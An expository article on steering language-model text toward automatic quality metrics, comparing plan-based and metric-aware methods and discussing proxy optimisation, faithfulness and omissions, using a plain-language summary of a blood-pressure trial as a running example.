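# Steering language-model outputs toward a quality metric: through a plan, through the metric itself, and the risk of optimising a proxy

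## Quality estimators and the two ways to steer toward them

A quality estimator, or metric, is an automatic scorer used in place of human judgement. Developers of language models rely on these scorers because comparing two versions of a system can mean grading thousands of outputs, and human readers are slow and expensive. Scorers were originally applied only to finished text. Developers now also use them to steer the writing: they put the scoring criteria in the model's instructions, generate many drafts and keep the one with the best score, or train the model to score higher. They can also steer the output without using the metric, for instance by giving the model a plan. The difference matters because a score is weaker evidence of a text's quality when it has been used to shape that text.

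As a running example, suppose researchers gave 400 adults with high blood pressure either a new tablet or a placebo for twelve weeks. Blood pressure fell by 4 points more in the tablet group, 12 in 100 people on the tablet felt dizzy compared with 5 in 100 on the placebo, and the trial was too short to show whether the tablet prevents strokes. A language model has to turn the trial report into a plain-language summary, a short account for readers without medical training. This is a realistic task. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, a blinded randomised trial, found the model's summaries as good as the human ones on information and detail. Assessors accepted the model's summaries for publication alongside a review in two-thirds of their assessments, and the human ones in a third.

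The generator is the language model together with its prompt and its decoding procedure, the rule that turns the model's word probabilities into text.

### What an estimator takes in and returns

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, write most metrics as a function M(x, h(x), r) that returns a judgement, normally a number. The input is x, such as the trial report, h(x) is the generator's output, and r is a reference, usually a text that a person wrote from the same input. Some metrics are computed without the input or without the reference. Translation researchers use "quality estimation" only for scoring without a reference, but a wider sense that includes scoring with one is more useful for comparing methods across tasks.

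Word-overlap scores are the simplest quality estimators. The two best known, ROUGE and BLEU, count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with the reference. Suppose the reference says "The tablet lowered blood pressure a little". The output "The tablet reduced blood pressure slightly" repeats four of those seven words, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57, on the simplest version of ROUGE. The output "The tablet raised blood pressure a little" repeats six of the seven and scores 0.86, although it reverses the finding. Word-overlap scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the output is identical to the reference. *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* applied three of them, on this scale, to medical summaries.

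A learned scorer predicts how a person would rate a text. *LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022) trained one for simplified sentences on 12,000 ratings of 2,400 simplifications from 24 systems. Raters marked overall quality from 0 to 100, and each mark was converted to the number of standard deviations from that rater's own average, to adjust for harsh and lenient raters. The scorer takes the original sentence, the simplified one and one or more human references. An encoder turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a small network combines the vectors, their products and their differences into one predicted rating per reference. The highest prediction becomes the score. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. For display, LENS converts the score into the percentage of a standard normal curve that lies below it, so a displayed 84 means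 a predicted rating about one standard deviation above average, not a predicted mark of 84 out of 100.

A general language model can also act as judge, without special training on ratings. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, asked five models to rate the reading ease of scientific summaries from 1 to 5. In their best prompt, they told the judge to assume an adult reader, ignore readability formulas and give a reason with the score. G-Eval, one of the methods included in *AutoMetrics* (2025), is more elaborate. It first expands a criterion into numbered evaluation steps. The judge then writes a short rationale and ends with a digit from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the five possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, ŝ = Σ s·P(s). For example, if the judge puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 5, the score is 4.4.

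Some scorers of this sort have names other than "metric" in the literature. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models, which supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, do much the same job as metrics, but that the research community working on them seldom cites the one working on metrics.

### How researchers check a metric against readers

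All these numbers are proxies. Let m be the metric's score and q the true quality it should track, such as the considered judgement of competent readers. Nobody can collect q for every output, so researchers gather human ratings for a sample and compute their correlation with the metric's scores on the same texts.

The most common measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Cachola and colleagues found that the most popular readability formula in their field, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, had a correlation of 0.16 with human ratings. The formula uses surface features such as syllable counts and sentence length. Most formulas put one summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome at college level or harder, probably because of its medical vocabulary. But the summary explains the syndrome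 as a very serious lung disease, and readers rated it 4.05 out of 5. The best of the five language-model judges reached 0.56, which still leaves about two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained (0.56 squared is 0.31). The sample was only 60 summaries of ten papers.

When the practical question is which of two outputs is better, it makes more sense to count pairs. A common measure is τ = (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs the metric orders as the human raters did and D is the number it orders the other way round. On a set of recent, difficult sentences, LENS scored 0.331, while two older metrics scored 0.149 and 0.112. LENS therefore ordered about two-thirds of the pairs correctly, compared with the half expected by chance. These were the easier pairs, because Maddela and colleagues kept only those on which all the raters agreed about the order and the ratings were more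 than five points apart.

Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the human raters. Agreement among the LENS raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.70 for the older systems and 0.32 for the newer set, partly because the newer outputs were closer in quality to human writing. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) accounts for this limit by scoring a metric 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average label, and 1 if it matches the consensus as closely as a single annotator does.

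Newer types of metric are not always better. Gehrmann tested how well scorers detect whether a news article supports its summary, using 7,793 examples with human labels. A scorer trained for this task reached a correlation of 0.59, while prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached between 0.42 and 0.50. Those two models agreed with each other on 89% of cases, while human raters agreed with one another on only 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text, which would make agreement between judges weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed metrics ranging from word overlap to language-model judges and found inconsistent correlations with human judgement across the whole range.

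Human ratings of a medical summary don't fully capture how well it helps readers understand the material. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 crowd workers read summaries of medical abstracts. The readers rated the machine-written summaries about as highly as the human-written ones, but answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Of ten automatic metrics, only QAEval, which works by question answering, predicted those answers to a statistically significant degree. LENS did not, though it was trained on single sentences rather than whole summaries. Higher-rated summaries did go with slightly better answers. But a scorer that predicted ratings perfectly could still miss a difference in what readers understood, so anyone validating a metric has to decide first whether q means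 ratings or comprehension.

A separate worry is that m may lose its value as a measure once developers pursue it, as measures tend to do when they become targets. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It goes back to a paper on British monetary policy that he wrote for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, where the Reserve Bank of Australia locates the first reference to it. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the audit of British universities.

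### Steering with and without the metric

A developer who wants better summaries of the blood-pressure trial could start from a plan, an intermediate description of what the output should contain or how its parts should fit together, fixed before the generator writes the text. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a ready model. Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, list headings for its authors, and four of them make a usable plan:

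- what the researchers wanted to find out
- what they did
- what they found
- what the limitations of the evidence are

Alternatively, the developer could use a learned scorer like LENS that predicts how readers would rate the whole summary from 0 to 100, and steer the generator toward high scores.

What separates the two routes is whether any information from the metric reaches the process that produces the output. Information here means the metric's definition, its scores or its gradients (the direction in which a small change would raise the score). If none gets through, the steering is metric-agnostic. If some does, it is metric-aware. In the notation of Pombal and colleagues, a metric-aware generator is h(x; M) where a metric-agnostic one is h(x), and a developer who then evaluates with M, or with a related metric, has what they call metric interference. Since information can arrive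 in small or large amounts, the cases form a gradation:

1. The metric only measures. The developer writes the four-point plan, the generator produces the summaries, and the scorer runs on the finished texts. This is metric-agnostic, provided nobody revises the plan after seeing the scores.
2. A developer picks among plans by score. Say she tries ten plans on fifty trials and keeps the plan whose summaries average highest. The generator never receives a score, but her choice carries information from the metric: at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which then serve for every later summary. This is weakly metric-aware. Automatic prompt optimisers repeat such choices over many rounds, and the word "weakly" soon stops applying.
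3. The criteria are in the prompt. The generator gets a description of what the scorer rewards, though no scores. This is metric-aware, but the effect is uncertain. When Guo and colleagues prompted a model to prioritise one rating criterion at a time, the summaries written for simplicity received the lowest simplicity ratings.
4. Scores select outputs. In best-of-N the generator writes N summaries of the trial, perhaps twenty, and the developer's program keeps the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the summary that is on average most similar to the others according to a metric. Either way the metric now acts on each individual output.
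5. Scores train the model. The scorer may filter the training examples or reward the model's own attempts. Afterwards the developer can remove the scorer altogether, and its influence stays in the model's weights.

The third case is the hardest to check because the label depends on where the instruction came from, and published methods do not always make that clear. A prompt that asks for short sentences contains nothing from the metric if its author wrote it because they think short sentences help patients, but it contains part of the metric if they copied the same words from the judge's instructions.

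Having a plan does not settle the matter either, because the plan brings the metric into the process if the developer trained the planning model on the scorer's ratings. A plan can also raise the score even if the metric played no part in making the plan. For example, the plan may call for stating the limitations, and the readers whose ratings trained the scorer may like summaries that do so.

A generator is "agnostic" only relative to a particular metric. Modern language models have already been trained extensively on human preferences and with reward models, so none starts from a neutral position. Guo and colleagues found that machine-written summaries scored as more readable than human-written ones on three standard formulas, and they suggest that the models favour surface readability even when not prompted to.

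Neither label is standard. Pombal and colleagues use "metric-agnostic improvement" for the gain from replacing a translation model with a larger one. Papers on decoding sometimes call a method agnostic to the metric because it works with any metric the user chooses, but such a method is metric-aware in the sense defined above. *Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "metric-aware optimization" for a system in which predicted scores guide edits to a prompt. Its metrics grade the prompt, for example on how stable the responses to it are, and not the finished text. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) uses "metric-aware inference" more narrowly still, for a method that applies when the model has to answer with a number. The method samples several answers and computes from them the answer with the best expected result under the chosen error measure (for squared error,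 the mean). Translation researchers mostly use "quality-aware decoding" for choosing outputs with a metric's help, as in *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2023) and *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, 2025).

### Consistency and faithfulness

Consistency is how reliably a method reaches its target across repeated runs, inputs and independent metrics. The target for the four-point plan is a summary that covers all four points, and the target for the scorer might be a score of at least 80. To measure consistency, a developer would run the generator twenty times on the blood-pressure trial and once on each of fifty other trials, then check the results with a second scorer that was not used for steering. A method whose scores alternate between 95 and 75 is less consistent than one whose scores stay near 82, even though its average of 85 is higher.

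The notion is close to what *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) calls steerability, a model's ability to reliably satisfy a wide set of specific user goals. The paper points out that test sets drawn from ordinary chats over-represent common requests. People often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter, so a model can look dependable until someone asks for the rare combination. Summarisation research also uses the term "factual consistency", which refers to faithfulness rather than to consistency across repeated runs.

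Faithfulness means that an output stays true to its source text and follows the request. A summary for patients that says the tablet prevents strokes is unfaithful to the trial, which could not show that. A summary that reports the fall in blood pressure correctly but omits the requested limitations is unfaithful to the request, even though every sentence is true.

Readers are poorly placed to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 lay participants rated health summaries on nine qualities, including how factually aligned each summary appeared to be with the scientific abstract. The researchers treat this alignment rating as perceived faithfulness and measure verified faithfulness separately, against the source. The scorer in the running example learns from reader ratings, so at best it picks up perceived faithfulness.

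A good summary for patients may explain that a placebo is a dummy pill, even if that definition isn't in the trial report. A faithfulness check that strictly compares the summary with its source will mark this as an error, but an explanation that is true and serves the request should count as faithful. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used an automatic check that flagged hallucinations at a rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human experts, against 9.6% in machine-written scientific summaries. The two sets came from different data, but the study attributes the difference to context the experts added for lay readers.

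In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields preferred the machine-simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But the study also found that simplification could improve surface readability while damaging fidelity to the science, so experts edited the outputs to preserve their meaning.

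## Steering through a plan

A plan separates deciding what a text will contain from deciding how to word it. Without a plan, a language model makes both decisions together. For the blood-pressure trial, the four Cochrane headings determine part of the content in advance, but the same headings would fit any trial. Most methods that researchers have tested go further and make a new plan for each document, using that document's own facts.

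### From plan to finished text

An ordinary summariser models P(s | d), the probability of a summary s given a document d. A planning summariser first models P(c | d), the probability of a plan c given the document, and then P(s | c, d), so it uses both the plan and the document to write the summary. The plan can come from a person, from a prompt to the generator, or from a model trained to plan. Training requires example plans, which summarisation datasets don't include, so researchers usually derive them from the human-written reference summaries. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) extracted the names, dates and numbers from each reference summary and listed them in front of it. The model learned from these examples to write the list first and then the summary.

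Much of the appeal of a plan is that someone can check it before the writing starts. A plan is shorter than a text, and its errors are easier to see. Suppose the model's plan for the trial summary wrongly includes "fewer strokes". A program that only looks up words would miss the error, since the trial report does mention strokes, but a person could delete the item before any sentence depends on it. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) describes a web application that lets users edit the plan and then rewrites the summary to match.

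A second model can also edit the plan to raise a metric. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, on a system that discusses topics using Wikipedia passages. They call the generator's original plan metric-agnostic and the edited plan metric-aware. The editing model was trained on the plans behind the top 30% and bottom 30% of training replies, ranked by two automatic scores, one for support in the passage and one for fit with the conversation. For plans made of keywords, nine rounds of editing raised the combined automatic score from 0.455 to 0.479, while human ratings of the same two qualities fell from 0.822 to 0.811. With only 100 examples, the drop in human ratings is small enough to be noise, but the automatic gain clearly did not carry over to them. The edited plans tended to produce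 shorter, blander replies, which the conversation score favours.

The model can write the plan and the text in one pass or in two. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, tried both on government reports. In one version, a single prompt asked for 30 key sentences followed by a summary. In the other, the model picked the sentences first, and a new prompt then gave it those sentences and the report. The two-prompt version had more word overlap with the reference summaries for all three models tested. In a single pass, a long plan can also leave too little room for the text. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, found that some plans ran so long that the model reached its output limit partway through the summary.

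The last step is to compare the finished text with the plan, most simply by calculating the share of plan points that appear in the text. A high share means that the text followed the plan, but the text can still be inaccurate if the plan contained errors.

### Kinds of plan

The entity chain of Narayan, Zhao and colleagues is the barest kind of plan. For the blood-pressure trial it might read "400 adults | twelve weeks | 4 points | 12 in 100 | 5 in 100". One of their examples, for a two-sentence summary of a film, lists Frozen and Disney for the first sentence and Princess Anna, Kristoff and Snow Queen Elsa for the second. Chains are easy to extract and to check against a source, but they leave out a lot. The trial's chain doesn't show that the 12 in 100 felt dizzy, or that they were taking the tablet.

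A question-and-answer plan pairs each fact with a question that shows what it means, such as "How many people on the tablet felt dizzy? 12 in 100." *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) introduced these plans as "blueprints" and reported more factual output than from models without a plan. To make the training examples, a question-writing model produces more questions than needed, and filters discard the poor ones. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) drops the requirement that each question come with an answer taken from the source, so a plan can include a question that no short phrase answers, such as why the trial cannot show whether the tablet prevents strokes.

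Other plans consist of pieces of the source, such as the 30 key sentences of Du and colleagues. *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) uses smaller pieces, roughly single clauses. In a jokey article about the actor Chuck Norris, such a plan can keep the clause about his 75th birthday and drop the joke in the rest of the sentence. For the trial, one piece might be "the trial was too short to show whether the tablet prevents strokes". The planner of Adams and colleagues can only copy, so everything in the plan occurs in the source. The models used by Du and colleagues write the key sentences themselves and sometimes reword them, which helps with rambling meeting transcripts but means the plan may include things the source doesn't say.

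An outline can also carry a word budget. A 200-word summary of the trial might have 30 words for the aim, 50 for the methods, 80 for the results and 40 for the limitations. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) use a main prompt that instructs the model to number every word of a draft until it reaches the target, and then to rewrite the same words as a paragraph. In a second prompt, they have the model outline the key information first and then expand the outline while counting.

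A plan can also list tasks instead of content. Lewenberg, Sheftel and Karov (2025), in *Plan Before You Write*, break a writing job into sub-tasks and add reflection steps, in which the model reviews and improves the plan. For the trial, the tasks might be to list what a patient would want to know, find the figure for each item, check the list for missing harms, and only then write a draft. Reflection is metric-agnostic as long as the review instructions don't come from the scorer. Xiong, Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond Outlining*, alternate between planning and writing because they find that a system has little room to adapt when the outline is made entirely in advance.

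### How a plan can raise a score it never mentions

As the stated-limitations example showed, a plan can raise an output's score from a scorer trained on readers' ratings without using anything from that scorer. A plan can raise word overlap with a reference summary in the same way. If the plan for the trial summary includes the dizziness figures because patients need them, the reference summary probably includes them for the same reason.

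Du and colleagues measured a large effect of this sort. With Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, planning in two steps raised ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on shared words in the same order, from 43.1 to 47.2 out of 100. The prompts did not mention ROUGE. But the summaries also grew from 491 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 709. When the researchers replaced the model's key sentences with ones chosen by LexRank, a simple algorithm from 2004, the score still reached 46.8. Most of the gain therefore came from having some selection of source sentences, or from writing more, and little from the model's judgement of what mattered. On meeting transcripts, the same method added only 0.4 points.

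Their faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. SummaC, which tests whether the source implies each sentence of the summary, rose from 48.0 to 65.7. FActScore, the percentage of a summary's individual facts that a language model finds supported in the source, rose only from 90.0 to 91.1. With the larger Qwen3-32B, SummaC rose by almost 13 points and FActScore fell slightly, possibly because a summary built around source sentences stays close to their wording, which could raise its SummaC score without making it more faithful.

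A plan can also leave the score unchanged or lower it. In experiments by Chawla and colleagues, a model using unedited keyword plans scored 0.455 on the combined automatic measure, compared with 0.481 without a plan. Human raters scored the two about equally, at 0.822 with plans and 0.816 without.

Every prompt in *Plan-and-Write* states the required number of words, so the prompts are metric-aware for length but metric-agnostic for the quality ratings that a language-model judge later gave the summaries. Akinfaderin and colleagues gave six models a single document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, and asked each model for five summaries at each of eight lengths between 20 and 5,000 words. The table compares the better of two plain prompts with the prompt that numbers the words. The length error is the average percentage by which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries missed their target length.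 The judge's ratings run from 0 to 1.

| | Plain prompt | Word-numbering prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length error | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Completeness | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.87 |

One of the two planning prompts gave the most accurate length for four of the six models. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large did better with a plain prompt. The rise in relevance is striking because the word-numbering prompt does not ask for relevance. Better content planning probably doesn't explain the rise, since the prompt that asked for an outline of the key information scored only 0.73 on relevance and 0.94 on faithfulness. With only one document, it's hard to tell what does explain it. When the task was to write a story, planning made the length less accurate for five of the six models.

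Human judgments are better evidence that planning improves quality as well as scores. Lewenberg and colleagues report that 79.4% of participants ranked the planned texts as more interesting. *Navigating the Path of Writing* (2025) tested outlines on material drawn from blog posts, and both professional writers and language-model judges found the resulting texts better. Neither result shows whether the texts were more accurate, and an invented detail can make a text more interesting.

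### Where planning fails

A plan helps only if its contents are true, and models invent facts in plans as they do in summaries. In their 2021 entity-chain experiments, Narayan and colleagues dealt with this by deleting from the plan anything that did not occur in the source. For a news story about a footballer, the model produced the plan "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and wrote that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. Leahy's first name is Luke, and neither "Liam" nor "two" was in the article as the model received it, so the program cut the plan to "Walsall | Falkirk | Leahy". With the shortened plan, the model wrote that Walsall had signed Leahy "on a free transfer".

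The wrong name and the length of the contract are both gone, although the length was correct according to the human-written reference. The free transfer appears in neither the edited plan nor the reference, and a check on names and numbers can't catch it.

The researchers measured the effect by collecting three faithfulness ratings per summary, each from 1 to 5. The harder half of the test used 50 articles whose reference summaries mention names or numbers not found in the article. The rows show results for training on all the examples and for training on only those whose reference summaries mention only names and numbers found in the article.

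| Training data | No plan | Plan | Edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 3.15 | 3.31 | 3.53 |
| Filtered examples | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.85 |

Editing the plan helped in both rows, though neither gain was statistically significant. Combining filtered data with edited plans did significantly better than both models without a plan. Narayan and colleagues point out that planning alone was not enough, because a model that learns from plans with unsupported entities will produce more of them.

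Editing the plan lowered ROUGE scores, so a developer who used only ROUGE would have rejected a change that human raters scored as more faithful. For the model trained on all examples, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell from 49.0 to 44.9 on articles of this harder type. The references contain the names and numbers that the editing removes, so a summary loses points for leaving them out.

Four years later, Grenander and colleagues found much less benefit on harder material. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to summarise short stories and television transcripts. The plans were question-and-answer pairs, short lists of events, or both. One event in a science-fiction story was "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious". No plan the model made itself raised ROUGE by as much as one point over the model without a plan.

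Two of the researchers then read five of the stories and checked the summaries claim by claim. The stories supported 75% of the claims in summaries written without a plan, and between 68% and 78% in those written with the six planning methods. Planning did not reliably improve accuracy because the plans contained invented events about as often as the unplanned summaries did. The model did follow its plans. When it wrote a list of events and then the summary in one pass, at least 92% of the plan points appeared in the summary.

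The researchers also gave the model better plans, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from the human reference summaries. A working system couldn't use such plans, because writing them requires the finished summary. Coverage of the story's main events rose to 74%, ten points above the best other method, and the share of supported claims rose to 85%, six points above the best other method. Even with plans that were almost free of errors, about one claim in seven was unsupported, because the model followed the plan but also added details it had made up. Differences of a few points mean little with five stories, but there was no sign of the large improvement that advocates of planning had hoped for.

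These findings don't directly contradict those of Du and colleagues, who used larger models and judged the results mainly with automatic metrics. The type of source text may also matter. A planner can pick out the sentences that state a government report's main findings, but a television transcript often has no sentences that state the plot, so readers have to infer it from the dialogue.

The text can also fail by departing from a sound plan. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write whole books from a series of increasingly detailed plans. They scored how well each chapter followed its plan on a scale from 1 (reported as 0%) to 7 (100%). The first chapter averaged 73.1%, the second 65.4% and the last one evaluated 50.8%, or about 4 out of 7. The first chapter has an advantage because the model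 writes it straight from the plan for the whole book and plans the other chapters afterwards. Even excluding the first chapter, the scores trend downward over the course of the book.

Parts of the user's request were also lost between one level of planning and the next. For original fiction, the short preview of the book matched the user's request at 93.7%, but the book plan matched the preview at only 54.2%, and the first chapter matched the book plan at 39.2%. Each extra level gives a system more detail to write from, but also another chance to omit something the user asked for.

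The same model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of the company's tests of a good first chapter, and Claude Opus 4.8 on four of them. These results are weak evidence about planning itself, because the model had also learned its prose from about 6,000 published books. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the plan, because it ran seven writing systems, four of which use outlines, on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No system was best at every length from a chapter to a book. The ranking of the outlines agreed only moderately with the ranking of the texts written from them, so a developer can't judge a planning method by its outlines alone. The comparison is small, with about 89 samples for the outlines and six for the texts, and one model both wrote and judged them. Whether newer and stronger models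 gain more from plans remains largely untested.

The last failure is omission. Suppose the plan for the trial summary lists the fall in blood pressure and the uncertainty about strokes, but not the dizziness. Both checks pass, because every item in the plan is in the trial report and reaches the summary, but a patient who reads the summary doesn't learn about the side effect.

Du and colleagues tested SumCoT, which seems to have this weakness. In this method, the model answers guiding questions about the document and then writes the summary from its answers. With Qwen3-8B on government reports, ROUGE-L fell from 43.1 to 34.2 and the average length fell from 491 tokens to 307, while FActScore stayed at 90. The summaries contained fewer facts, though these were as well supported as before. In meeting summaries, the method often left out who had made a point and why the group reached its decision.

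Omissions may also become more common as the text gets longer. Grenander and colleagues inspected the plans that Claude had made from reference summaries. The plans for television episodes contained 99% of the key facts, while those for the much longer story summaries contained 84%. To find omissions, someone has to search the source for facts missing from the plan, which takes more work than checking that each item in the plan appears in the source.

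### Ranking several plans by score

A developer who doesn't know which plan is best can write from several and let a scorer choose among the results. Adams and colleagues built a system that summarizes news articles this way. One model makes 16 different plans by copying clauses from the article, and a second model writes one summary from each plan. A ranking model called BRIO then picks one of the summaries.

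The plans are meant to make the candidates differ in content. Beam search, a standard way to generate several likely outputs, produced 16 summaries with only 6.3 distinct selections of content on average, while using plans raised the number to 13.0. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the winning summaries scored 23.8 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, compared with 23.1 for the best method without plans. The gain was almost two points on New York Times articles and close to zero on a dataset of one-sentence summaries.

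For 100 articles, human annotators also checked how many facts from the reference each summary contained. The system with plans scored 0.442, and a system with the same ranker but no plans scored 0.368. This is evidence of better content, but not of better faithfulness, which the researchers did not set out to study.

The system is metric-aware, even though each summary comes from a plan. BRIO was trained to rank summaries as ROUGE would, so it stands in for ROUGE on articles that have no reference. It also selects a summary separately for each article, which is best-of-N with N = 16.

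The system would still depend on ROUGE without the ranker. The researchers built the training plans by adding whichever clauses most increased the ROUGE score against the reference, and they used ROUGE to choose which version of each model to keep. A ROUGE score for this system therefore involves metric interference at every stage, so the human check matters more.

In a further test, about one-third of the improvement came from the plans and two-thirds from sampling and ranking. When GPT-3.5 summarised 1,000 articles, a single summary per article averaged 17.3 on ROUGE-2. Sampling 16 summaries without plans and using BRIO to choose one raised the average to 19.2, and adding the plans raised it to 20.1.

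## Telling the generator what the metric rewards

Adams and colleagues used a metric in training and ranking. A developer can also describe the metric to the generator in its prompt. For the blood-pressure trial, she might start with "Summarise this trial report for patients in about 200 words" and then gradually reveal more about the metric.

| What she reveals | What she adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
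| The name of a quality | "Make the summary clear and complete." |
| A written rubric | "Give the fall in blood pressure, give the dizziness figures for both groups, state what the trial could not show, and explain the word 'placebo'." |
| The scoring rule | "Each of these four items earns 25 points. Each sentence of more than 25 words costs 5 points." |
| The scores of earlier drafts | "Your last draft scored 70. It left out the dizziness figures and had one long sentence. Revise it." |

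A model given only the name of a quality, such as "clear", has to rely on its own interpretation of the word, which may differ from the judge's. Such a mismatch could explain why the summaries written for simplicity got the lowest simplicity ratings in the study by Guo and colleagues. A rubric brings the two interpretations closer. The scoring rule adds the weights, and with them easy ways to gain points. For example, splitting a 26-word sentence in two saves 5 points whether or not it helps a patient.

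A name, rubric or rule describes what the developer meant the metric to reward. Scores also show what it does reward, including by mistake. If the judge gives full marks to a draft that swaps the two groups' dizziness figures, the next draft will probably keep the error.

### Deriving the instructions from examples

Developers often don't know which qualities to name, or how much of each a task needs. A common shortcut is to put good examples in the prompt and let the model infer both. In *Beyond In-Context Learning*, Do, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut for length by showing five small models five dialogue summaries of exactly 17 tokens each. Fewer than 5% of the summaries the models then wrote had that length, and the models' average lengths ranged from 35 to 281 tokens.

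The LongGuide method turns examples into explicit instructions. It needs at most 50 examples, each pairing an input with a human-written answer, such as a trial report with its published summary for patients.

1. The generator looks at random batches of the examples. For each batch, it picks the five most important qualities from a list of 27, which includes brevity, relevance and informativeness.
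2. It rates the human answers from 1 to 5 on every quality it picked, and LongGuide averages the ratings.
3. It puts the averages into words. A 5 for brevity might become "very concise", and a 4 for informativeness "a good amount" of information. The result is the metric guideline.
4. A program finds the minimum, maximum and average length of the human answers, in words and in sentences. These figures make up the output-constraint guideline, for example 5 to 51 words with an average of 22.
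5. LongGuide tries four prompts on the examples (with neither guideline, with each one alone, and with both) and keeps the one with the highest ROUGE-L.

The metric guideline targets the level that the human answers reached rather than the highest possible score. Do and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B without the ratings, telling it simply to optimise the chosen qualities. With three examples in the prompt, its ROUGE-L on a text-simplification task fell from 41.4 to 35.5, below the 39.5 it reached with no guidelines. The researchers attributed such drops to wrongly captured task properties and to conflicts between the metrics. A summary of the trial, for example, cannot be both as brief and as informative as possible.

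The next table shows what each guideline contributes. It gives ROUGE-L for Mistral 7B with no examples in the prompt.

| | Dialogue summaries | News summaries | Text simplification | English–Japanese translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 22.2 | 19.2 | 36.6 | 13.1 |
| Metric guideline | 27.8 | 18.4 | 38.2 | 8.7 |
| Output-constraint guideline | 27.6 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 16.5 |
| Both | 28.4 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 15.8 |

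The length figures helped in every task except simplification, where human answers vary so much that the average is a poor guide. Across seven tasks and two models, with and without examples, the best-performing prompt included them in 25 of 28 settings. Do and colleagues attribute the largest gains to unguided outputs often being far longer than the human answers, so much of LongGuide's success comes from telling the model how much to write.

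Length figures taken from the wrong examples can make outputs worse. For a test of general chat requests, the researchers derived the guidelines from five examples in a different dataset. GPT-3.5's length-adjusted win rate was 11.1% without either guideline, 4.7% with the output-constraint guideline, and 19.1% with the metric guideline.

LongGuide uses ROUGE only at the last step, to choose among four prompts, which conveys at most 2 bits of information. Three human raters compared 50 outputs written with LongGuide against outputs written without it, and preferred the guided text overall in up to 92% of cases. On the individual qualities named in the metric guideline, they saw no difference in 64% of comparisons and an improvement in 28%. On the length constraints, LongGuide did better 95% of the time. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 are old models, and newer ones may gain less.

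### Letting an evaluator choose the edits

LongGuide writes its instructions once for a whole task. An optimiser can instead revise the prompt for each question, using an evaluator that points out what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues' evaluator is an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts, from a question and a prompt, whether the prompt will work. To train it, they ran 11,530 prompts ten times each and recorded whether each prompt produced the right answer more than half the time. On prompts held back from training, its predictions were correct 83.7% of the time.

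The evaluator also predicts four metrics that help to explain a failure:

- how probable the prompt makes the correct answer
- how similar repeated answers are to one another
- how much the prompt narrows the range of answers
- how widely the answers vary when there is no prompt, as a sign of the question's difficulty

When the evaluator predicts that a prompt will fail, the system computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each metric to find which one contributed most to that prediction. A diagnostic routine for that metric then suggests edits. If repeated answers differ too much, a typical edit is to specify the output format. For the trial summary, that could mean adding the four Cochrane headings.

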